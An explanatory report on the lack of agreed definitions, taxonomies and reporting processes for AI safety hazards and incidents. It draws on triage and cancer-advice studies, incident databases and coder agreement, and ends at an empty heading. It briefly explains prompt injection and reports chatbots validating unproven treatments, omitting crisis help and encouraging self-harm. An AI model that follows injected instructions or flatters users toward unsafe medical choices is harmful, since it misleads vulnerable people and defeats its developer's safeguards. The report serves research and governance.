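# Why there is no agreed way to classify, track and fix AI safety hazards, and how this affects coordination

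## What an AI safety hazard is and how it is meant to be handled

An AI safety hazard is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, such as a chatbot recommending a useless cancer treatment or a driving system misreading a road sign. Companies that build AI systems, outside researchers, governments and the people who maintain public databases of AI failures use different words for these hazards and sort them into different categories. No organisation gives each hazard a public number, as the software industry does for security holes. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) argued that this lack of agreement slows down tracking and repairing hazards. Its authors work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software and has its own staff for handling security holes in it.

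### A missing crisis message

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot that gives people health guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it with patient stories written by doctors. In one story, a 27-year-old with weeks of suicidal thoughts mentions that they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The team sent the story in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played down the symptoms, and whether there were obstacles to care such as lack of insurance. All 16 replies included a "Help is available" banner and a link to a crisis line. When the team added normal blood test results to the story and changed nothing else, none of the 16 replies included the banner.

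Ten of the 14 stories and versions about suicidal thoughts never produced the banner in 160 replies. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

OpenAI should plainly hear about this, but other companies' models also give answers that shift with the wording of a health question. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, asked 14 models from six vendors about cancer treatments between March and September 2025. They changed only a few key words, such as "effective" to "ineffective". When the wording promoted an unproven therapy or cast doubt on a proven one, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 5.1% to 14.4%. Rates for individual models ranged from under 1% to more than a third. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*,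 asked eight models positively and negatively worded questions about clinical trial abstracts. Two answers to the same positive question agreed about the evidence 76.2% of the time, and answers to a positive and a negative version agreed 72.0% of the time. That is a small drop, but the models were given the same abstracts each time. Someone who finds a weakness of this kind has to write to half a dozen companies, and then to the firms that build products on those companies' models.

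Researchers also use different names for overlapping behaviours. Kouzy and colleagues use the term "validation bias", Yun and colleagues use "framing effect", and Ramaswamy and colleagues use "anchoring" when a relative's reassurance changes a chatbot's advice. The reassurance changed the advice only in borderline cases, and mostly within medically acceptable limits. The behaviours may not have the same cause, but a person searching for earlier reports under one name could easily miss the others.

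Another difficulty is knowing whether anyone has fixed the fault. Pulse Today, a British news site for health professionals, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect typical use of the product and that the model is continuously updated. The researchers tested the model at a single point in time and plan to test later versions, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, an announcement by their hospital, Mount Sinai.

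A second test may not settle the matter, because the result depends partly on how the question is asked. The study found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of its replies to emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergency stories to six other models. With the original wording, which forced the models to choose one of four letters, 17% of replies recommended too little urgency. When the stories were rewritten as a patient might tell them and the models answered in free prose, the figure was 50%. However, all of those failing answers advised same-day care, which the scoring placed one level below the emergency department. When the models had to answer the same patient-style messages with a letter, the figure was 21%. A developer could therefore present a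 lower figure after an update as an improvement when only the test had changed. The crisis banner is easier to test because it either appears or does not, but the tester still has to use the wording that set off the fault.

### The working terms

The table defines six recurring terms as they are used here, with the chatbot as the example. The examples are invented, except for the missing banner.

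| Term | Working sense | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The broadest term: a hazard, a vulnerability or any other unwanted behaviour, whether or not harm has occurred | The missing banner, whatever its cause |
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm | The banner fails to appear when a message includes normal blood results |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability | A gap that lets an outsider tamper with the training data and switch the banner off |
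| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A suicidal user sees no banner, and a friend happens to step in |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm | A suicidal user sees no banner, seeks no help and comes to harm |
| Taxonomy | A set of categories, with rules for assigning cases to them | A list with entries for "self-harm" and "medical advice", and a rule for choosing between them |

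Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard goals of computer security: secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system, and it keeps running.

The patients in the ChatGPT Health study were fictional, so the study found a hazard but not an incident. A database that accepts only actual harm would exclude it. Sources define these terms differently, and some count near misses as incidents. Even "hazard" and "vulnerability" can overlap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it gives is that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

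### Safety and security

AI safety and AI security are separate professions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it still matches. An eavesdropper could do the same damage to the message but attach a new checksum that matches the altered version. To protect against that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

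Sidhpurwala and colleagues word the distinction differently, defining security as protecting the AI system from threats and safety as ensuring that the system does not itself harm users, society or the environment. On either account, the missing banner is a safety matter because the banner can disappear without an attack.

Many faults are harder to classify as either safety or security problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, and the model follows them instead of its developer's. This is a security problem because it is an attack, but it may also harm people if the model produces toxic content or reveals someone's health records. Safety flaws can also create security problems. Lin and colleagues point out that attackers can use a model's predictable bias, which is a safety flaw, to spread targeted disinformation. They add that a patch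 for a safety flaw can open a new way in for attackers.

The distinction between vulnerabilities and hazards matters because they are often handled by different people or in different ways. Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat a vulnerability as something already present in the software or model, which calls for a fast response once somebody finds it. They say that hazards may surface years after release, because ideas of what is harmful change, and that an output that offends one group may not trouble another. Judging hazards takes ethicists, policymakers and the public as well as engineers. They therefore recommend separate but parallel processes that exchange information. However, most people who report a fault do not make the distinction, so the developer has to decide which kind it is on receipt. The field also uses the terms loosely. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety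 Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under "safety".

### From discovery to repair

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of AI incidents into five steps: defining, classifying, monitoring, reporting and analysing. This report adds a sixth step, repair, which is the purpose of the other five. The paper's scheme covers incidents, but a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone needs much the same steps.

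Someone first **defines** what counts as a hazard. That definition determines every later step, including what people look for, what they record and what they must report by law. A company that counted only harm to real users would have nothing to log about the missing banner.

Classifying a hazard means assigning it a category from a taxonomy, so that others can find it and count it alongside similar ones. The category may describe what went wrong inside the system or what harm could follow, and a single hazard may need both kinds.

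**Monitor.** Once a system is in use, automated filters screen its inputs and outputs, and slower checks review the logs later. They miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the way aviation collects near misses. Monitoring also includes triage, the first check of a signal or report to decide whether it is valid, how serious it is and who should handle it.

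**Report.** The finder reports the fault to the developer, a public database or an authority, or to all three. The report must include the product version, the exact prompt and the reply, so that someone else can reproduce the fault.

**Analyse.** Investigators reconstruct how one event happened, or compare many events to find patterns. Comparison works only if the records use common categories and contain the same kinds of information, so disagreement at the earlier steps makes it harder.

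**Fix.** The developer reproduces the fault, works out a remedy, coordinates its release with others affected by the fault, and tracks the case until it is closed. A good repair also includes a test that would catch the fault if it returned. This work is called remediation, a general term for any action that removes a hazard, reduces it or repairs its effects. To fix the missing banner, OpenAI might retrain the model or add a separate program that looks for talk of suicide and ignores the blood results.

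### How software security does it

The software industry took decades to build a chain of this kind, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues call "flawed-yet-functional". It depends on a few shared conventions.

- **Coordinated disclosure** means that the finder tells the affected developers first and gives them time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. During this period, the embargo, only a small group of trusted parties knows the details.
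- **A CVE identifier** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the unique public number of one known vulnerability.
- **A CWE class** (Common Weakness Enumeration) names the type of underlying mistake, which thousands of separate vulnerabilities may have in common.
- **A CVSS score** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity on a scale from 0 to 10.

Coordination depends mostly on the identifier. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, and professionals use the records to make sure they are discussing the same issue. Partner organisations around the world assign the identifiers, and a software project may contest one. Because the identifier is the same everywhere, a scanning program can check a company's computers for known vulnerabilities and use the severity scores to list the worst first, without anyone having to study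 each flaw again.

Ordinary vulnerabilities in an AI system can get CVE numbers. The missing banner would not normally qualify, because nobody exploits it to break into anything. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that bias and untrustworthy answers often fall outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability for the same reason, and they propose a parallel set of numbers for hazards.

### The claim of November 2024

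The paper states its central claim in one sentence, under the heading "Challenges". It says that a lack of consensus and understanding about how safety hazards should be "classified, tracked and perhaps even remediated" "delays effective tracking, coordination, and mitigation" of hazards that AI already presents. The rest of the paper proposes remedies: fuller documentation for models, the hazard numbers, a neutral committee to issue them and a panel to settle disputes. The paper therefore asserts that consensus is lacking, that this causes delays, and that its proposals would help. Evidence for one of these assertions need not support the others.

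There is no consensus on what an AI safety hazard is or how to handle one, as anyone can check by comparing definitions, taxonomies and forms. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point to more than ten bodies working on overlapping parts of AI safety and security. They also say that the field has plenty of safety taxonomies but lacks agreement on vocabulary.

It is hard to establish that the lack of consensus causes delay. We would need to know when particular hazards were found, reported and fixed, and be able to separate time lost to confusion from time lost to other causes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer no such timings. They do name other things that could slow a repair, such as companies putting speed to market ahead of safety testing and model makers having no process for receiving reports. A company in a hurry might leave a hazard alone even if everybody agreed on what to call it. Red Hat's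 plain-language version is more guarded: without a standard reporting process, delayed coordination "could potentially" make an incident worse. Longpre and colleagues also write that poor coordination between recipients delays mitigation when a flaw affects several systems. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, which provides good evidence of duplicated effort and confusion over where to report, but does not show how much time was lost.

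The claim that shared processes would help is a prediction, and it could be wrong even if confusion does cause delay. A hazard may be too hard to define for assigning it a number to help much, or developers may decline to take part. Shared processes could also help for a reason other than reducing confusion. For example, a public record might embarrass a company into acting.

Later evidence firmly supports the first of these assertions. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of regulators and independent groups, and found that guidance exists for individual tasks but that definitions, classification, monitoring and reporting remain inconsistent across frameworks. They consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. In their view, several taxonomies can usefully coexist if they are used to answer different questions, but conflicting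 definitions cause real friction because legal duties depend on them. They stress that inconsistency hinders learning, since records that differ in what they count and contain are hard to compare. They do not measure whether hazards also stay unrepaired for longer.

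## Competing definitions of hazard and incident

People who work on AI use "hazard" in at least five senses, so someone counting hazards may be counting sources of danger, states of a system, events, broken promises or kinds of bad answer.

### What each definition of "hazard" counts

Safety engineers used the word "hazard" long before AI developers did. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a live wire is a hazard even if nobody is near it. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, which suits machinery better than software that screens loan applications.

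Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state, even if every part of both planes works. An analyst using this definition first decides which losses matter, then lists the states that could lead to them. The list can be short because many faults may produce the same state. For ChatGPT Health, one hazard might be "a suicidal user receives a reply with no route to help". Normal blood results in the message would be one of several possible causes.

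The OECD, an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, defines a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). This includes near misses, as well as features of a system's design, training or setting that could lead to harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reports that experts and policymakers discussed the wording for more than 18 months. The definition leaves each country free to decide which hazards to address.

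The OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards covers less than the definition allows, because it leaves out hazards that no journalist has written about. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's source, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat define a hazard as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Under this definition, a hazard is a departure from the maker's own description of the model. The paper's glossary differs slightly, referring to the design of a system or its software. The difference could matter for the missing banner, since a banner may come from software around the model.

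MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" for a type of harmful answer. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* describes an early version with 13 hazards, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. The benchmark tested seven of them. The number of hazards stays at 13 however many faults a model has, and testers count the answers that fall under each. The missing banner is hard to place in these categories because they describe dangerous content in an answer, not something left out.

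Two teams could therefore each report "four hazards" in the same chatbot with no overlap in what they found. One might have found four departures from the chatbot's documentation, while the other found four categories of bad answer.

### What each definition of "incident" counts

The OECD defines an incident almost the same way as a hazard, except that in an incident the AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Perset and Aranda include harm to mental health, harm from misuse, and harm from uses the maker did not intend. An incident can happen before release, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information.

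The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and researchers, has a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as an incident if it implicates an AI system and someone alleges that it harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors consider a system implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause.

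In this database, a near harm requires outside intervention. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm and therefore an incident. It usually isn't a near harm if the robot detects the movement and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another public repository. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and it must cause or potentially cause harm. The repository accepts controversies as well as incidents, according to a comparison of databases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for recording failures by AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

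People who come to AI from aviation also have to adjust to a different meaning of "incident". The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if the fire burns them. An aviation incident is therefore closer to what the OECD calls an AI hazard.

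### One hiring tool under seven definitions

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Staff test it on old applications before launch and find that it ranks women below equally qualified men. The employer launches it anyway, and it rejects women who should have had interviews. The table applies each definition to this case before and after the launch.

| Definition | Staff find the bias before launch | The tool rejects women |
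|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Doubtful, because the guide's "harm" does not clearly include losing a job | Still doubtful |
| Leveson | A hazard, if the analysts listed unfair rejection as a loss | A loss has occurred |
| OECD | A hazard, because it could plausibly lead to a breach of labour rights | An incident |
| Red Hat | A hazard if the tool's documentation promises fair ranking; probably not if it excludes bias | Same answer as before launch |
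| MLCommons, early version | Not a hazard, because none of the seven tested categories covers a biased ranking | Same answer as before launch |
| AI Incident Database | An "issue", the database's term for potential harm without a qualifying event | An incident, if a source alleges harm to identifiable applicants |
| AIAAIC | Not an incident while the finding stays inside the company | An incident only if it becomes public and is sudden enough |

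Some of these classifications could change even if the tool stayed the same. If someone leaked the staff's findings and the employer faced a public crisis, the case might meet AIAAIC's definition before any rejection, because that definition covers potential harm.

In the AI Incident Database, a concern about a hiring system could become an incident the first time the system ranks real applicants. Atherton and McGregor say that a concern becomes an incident when a system subjects an identifiable person or group to a consequential decision, and they include rankings among such decisions. However, they tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue if nobody can trace it to particular events. An outsider who knew only that the employer hired fewer women could therefore report only an issue, while the employer would hold the records that could trace the disparity to particular events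 and make it an incident.

Other employers may be about to buy the same tool, and they could not learn of the hazard from a database that records only actual harm until after the first rejection.

### Potential harm, allegations and slow harm

Part of the disagreement over potential harm is only about labels. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database classifies them as incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm as incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recounts that the OECD found significant variation on this point across regulations and databases. If each database marked its near misses, a researcher could convert one set of records into the other fairly easily. Otherwise, someone would have to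 reread the records.

The AI Incident Database added its "issue" category after two years of accumulating reports that did not meet its definition of an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) give the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. This was an issue rather than an incident because nobody had yet used such changes to cause harm.

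Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that "hazard" would become the dominant term, and planned to align the database's issues with the OECD's hazards. The database's October 2026 guide still uses "issue", although it explains the term partly as "a hazard".

Definitions differ more seriously on whether harm must be established or only alleged. The AI Incident Database records public allegations, and its editors do not judge whether they are true. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, the editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. McGregor and colleagues say that in most cases the choice between incident and issue depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter test.

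The OECD's definition omits the word "alleged", but a monitor that relies on news reports cannot establish harm either. Waiting for proof would delay records until courts or investigators had finished. Some allegations will turn out to be false, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or remove a record if the evidence of AI involvement is discredited. Allegations are enough for an early warning but would be a poor basis for a fine, so the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 define narrower legal categories.

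The definitions also differ on gradual harm. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event, whereas Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. A hiring tool that rejects a few more women each month may never produce a sudden event, though AIAAIC could still record it as a controversy.

Sometimes it is hard to identify even one victim. Paeth and colleagues describe a record about YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The videos may have harmed public debate, but it is unclear whether they harmed any particular viewer. In 2024 the editors chose to index cases like this as incidents, though they acknowledged that such cases were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 guide seems stricter, since it classes studies that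 report only a general pattern as issues.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. Paeth and colleagues reviewed them for cases that had been hard to fit to the editing rules. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

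Disinformation campaigns cause a similar problem. Each fake video may do some harm, but journalists often describe the campaign as a whole and leave out the details an editor would need to separate the videos.

Repeated failures are also difficult to classify. The same translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of users, and cars of the same model can crash in similar ways. Reports about the crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. The database uses the term "variant" for a separate incident that involves the same system as one already on file and has similar causes and harms.

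Editors also lack some of the facts. A developer may keep a system's configuration private, or the logs may no longer exist. Deciding whether the AI caused the harm means judging what would have happened without it, which no record can show directly. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect uncertainty to remain even if the law requires companies to report incidents. They point out that reporting systems in aviation and cybersecurity are useful despite similar gaps.

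The 2026 guide settles some of these questions. It treats a lawsuit, recall or official investigation as part of the original incident, so a regulator's inquiry into a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance does not count as a second one. It also allows separate records for a campaign and a single episode within it if both records are useful. The separate record makes the episode easier to find, but adding up the records will count it twice.

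Combining databases requires another rule, for deciding which records describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and uses a language model to match them. The paper instructs the model to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because a wrong merge erases an incident, whereas a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This is sensible, but it will tend to raise the total.

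Counting records and counting harms can give very different totals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024, each describing one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few of them covered many people at once. One of those few drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

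The number of records therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, since one broad statement from a company can add thousands of cases. Three of the 12 records described safety tests, which the 2026 guide would normally exclude from the incident collection unless they had consequences outside the test.

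Mengesha and colleagues recommend that, before counting anything, analysts state precisely who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm counts, and what period the count covers. This allows a second analyst to count the same thing, although it does not settle where an incident ends.

### Risk, harm and hazard in official reports

Official and company documents sometimes mix up the basic terms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) criticizes the *International AI Safety Report* for describing AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall founded AIAAIC and so has a stake in how others describe its work. The paper also says that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe causes harm only if something else goes wrong, and that a Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.

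Their own definition of risk is also unusual because it describes risks as negative impacts that "will occur", when many never do. Perset and Aranda use the more standard definition, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Yet they later include "AI-related risks" under hazards, which blurs the two terms again.

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks because reducing a risk can leave the hazard in place. A wet floor is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to slip and how badly they would be hurt. A warning sign lowers the risk, but the floor is still wet. Similarly, if an employer had a person check every rejection by a hiring tool biased against women, fewer women might lose interviews, but the tool would still be biased. Another employer using it without the check would have the original problem. If a report said only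 that "the risk has been addressed," that employer could not tell whether the tool was safe to use.

Pownall and Kanayama warn that such confusion can lead to misguided laws and to companies neglecting harm that is already happening. Their examples show that the confusion exists, but they do not link it to any particular bad law or delayed fix.

### Could a developer define its hazards away?

Under the Red Hat definition, whoever writes a model's description also influences which of its behaviours can count as hazards. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, testing and limits. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want each card to include a "Scope" field listing known problems that the developer cannot or does not intend to fix. In their example, prompt injections are out of scope for a language model with no protections. They expect developers to close reports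 about excluded problems as invalid.

If OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Health does not guarantee crisis messages, the missing banner would no longer count as a hazard under the definition, although a suicidal user would be in the same danger as before. The word "unexpected" in the definition creates a similar loophole, since a developer can hardly call a fault unexpected after documenting it.

A good reply to this objection is that nobody can judge a model's behaviour without knowing what the model is for. An image generator that produces gore is faulty if a school bought it for children, but may be working properly if a horror film studio bought it. Because groups disagree about what is harmful, a written statement of purpose gives the maker and the person reporting a fault a shared reference. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer a sample statement in which the maker promises images that are "safe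 for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias", a claim outsiders can test.

Exclusions would be public too. A supplier that admitted its hiring tool might rank women lower would probably lose customers. The next company can also learn from an exclusion what it has to do. For example, a firm building a chatbot for teenagers on a model without protections would know to add its own.

This reply works best for people who read the documentation and can choose another product, but job applicants usually can do neither. If the supplier excludes bias and the employer promises nothing, no one's stated scope covers the fault. The dispute panel that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose would not obviously help, because it would compare the evidence with the model card.

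The OECD's approach avoids this gap by including harm from unintended uses and misuse. A registry could use the OECD's test to decide whether to record a hazard, and the maker's stated scope to decide whether the maker had broken a promise. The biased hiring tool would then stay on record even if its supplier refused to fix it.

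## How taxonomies sort the same event differently, and what the counts can show

Two people can agree that an event is an AI incident and still classify it differently. Sidhu and colleagues divide incident taxonomies into those that sort by cause and those that sort by harm. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: a cause taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures; a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University; and a set from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that contains one of each.

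### Sorting by cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy labels an incident by the system's task, the technology behind it, and the technical fault that led to harm. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe how an annotator can work from press reports, which rarely explain the engineering. The annotator starts with the task, which is nearly always clear, then uses earlier incidents involving the same task, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and fault. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the passage that supports it.

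In a trial of GMF on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential". The average incident received 3.8 failure causes. Much of GMF's information about causes is therefore informed guesswork, though readers can see which labels are guesses. In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure", meaning that a system performed badly on cases unlike those in its training data, as the most common known fault, with 68 incidents.

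In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to combine published classifications of AI risk into one scheme. They could not, because broad causes such as "diffusion of responsibility" did not map onto narrow entries such as "noisy training data", so they built the two MIT taxonomies instead. By March 2025 the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Nine more frameworks brought the total above 1,700 that December, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

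The MIT causal taxonomy has three variables, each with an "other" option: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues classified 13% of the risks in the documents they reviewed as arising before deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies the same variables to 988 incidents and lists 22 of them, about 2%, as arising before deployment. The gap is probably due to what outsiders can see, because a poor choice of training data seldom becomes news until the finished product causes a problem.

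### Sorting by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown, distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or has no material effect. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and lets users add their own categories.

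CSET adapted this framework for the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their work. A case counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced harm, an AI system was involved, and the harm is directly linked to the system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows that applying this test reduces the number of incidents in transport from 28 to 21, and in arts and entertainment from 35 to 19.

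The MIT domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and failures and limitations of AI systems. Of the 988 incidents on the database's page, 283 fall under malicious actors and 261 under system failures. Human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms together account for about 40. Yet socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 76% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected, more than any other domain. These harms may be rarer than the literature suggests, but it is more likely that job losses and concentrated power do not happen as discrete events that a journalist can report.

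Sidhu and colleagues place the domain taxonomy in the harm family, but it fits there loosely. "Malicious actors" and the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" are causes rather than harms. Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the taxonomy has no category for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the category describes the car's failure but not the injury. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies these taxonomies to the database, therefore adds a separate scale of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories, ten from CSET and three new (psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse). Each has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

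### One arrest under four taxonomies

In Incident 72 of the AI Incident Database, a Palestinian man who worked in a West Bank settlement posted a Facebook photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". According to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*, the bulldozer added to the police's alarm because Palestinians had used such vehicles in attacks. Officers arrested the man although no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

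The GMF labels in the table come from Pittaras and McGregor. The other rows apply each taxonomy's published definitions to the same facts.

| Taxonomy | Labels for incident 72 | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Task: translation. Technology: neural network, distributional learning. Fault: distributional bias, limited training data | The arrest |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The technical fault, the kind of harm, and the officers' failure to check |
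| CSET | A tangible harm that occurred: one man's detention | Why the translation was wrong |
| MIT domain | One of "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness", "unequal performance across groups" or "overreliance and unsafe use" | The arrest, and whatever the three rejected categories would have shown |

Distributional learning means inferring a word's meaning from the words that tend to appear near it. It works less well for a language with many dialects and little training text, which is how reports on the incident described Arabic. An engineer at Facebook could respond to the GMF labels by collecting more Arabic examples, but the same labels would fit a mistranslated caption that nobody acted on.

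A lawyer looking for wrongful detentions would need the CSET labels. However, an annotator might be unsure whether the incident meets CSET's requirement of a direct link, since officers chose to make the arrest. The causal taxonomy has a similar problem, because a coder who regarded the police as the main cause would enter "human", and the incident would be counted in a different category.

The easiest remedy was probably to have someone who knew Arabic read the post. Only the "overreliance" subdomain suggests this remedy, but a coder who has to choose one subdomain could reasonably pick any of the other three.

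### How far trained people agree

Two people who classify at random will still agree some of the time, so a plain percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 cases into "safety" and "security". They agree on 80, and each labels 70 "safety". Both would choose "safety" by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and "security" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

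Kappa depends on how common each label is. If each coder had labelled 90 of the 100 cases "safety" and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be about −0.11. Raw agreement would be the same 80%, even though the coders would not have agreed on any security case.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified them separately, using the same instructions as the tracker's software. The team measured agreement on ordered scales with a weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement much more than a small one. Agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb, and 0.56, or "moderate", on the risk level each system would have under the EU AI Act.

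With only ten incidents, changing a single label moves the percentage agreement by ten points on a taxonomy with one label per incident. The severity figure is based on more data, because each reviewer rated every incident on ten kinds of harm. It may also be low partly because most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm, which would put most ratings at the bottom of the scale, as in the example with 90 safety cases.

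Mengesha and colleagues tested a simpler yes-or-no judgement, whether an incident matched a precise description of who was at risk and what happened to them. Agreement between human raters was still only partial. On the kappa scale, where 1 is full agreement, it averaged 0.56 for injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm.

### Language models as classifiers

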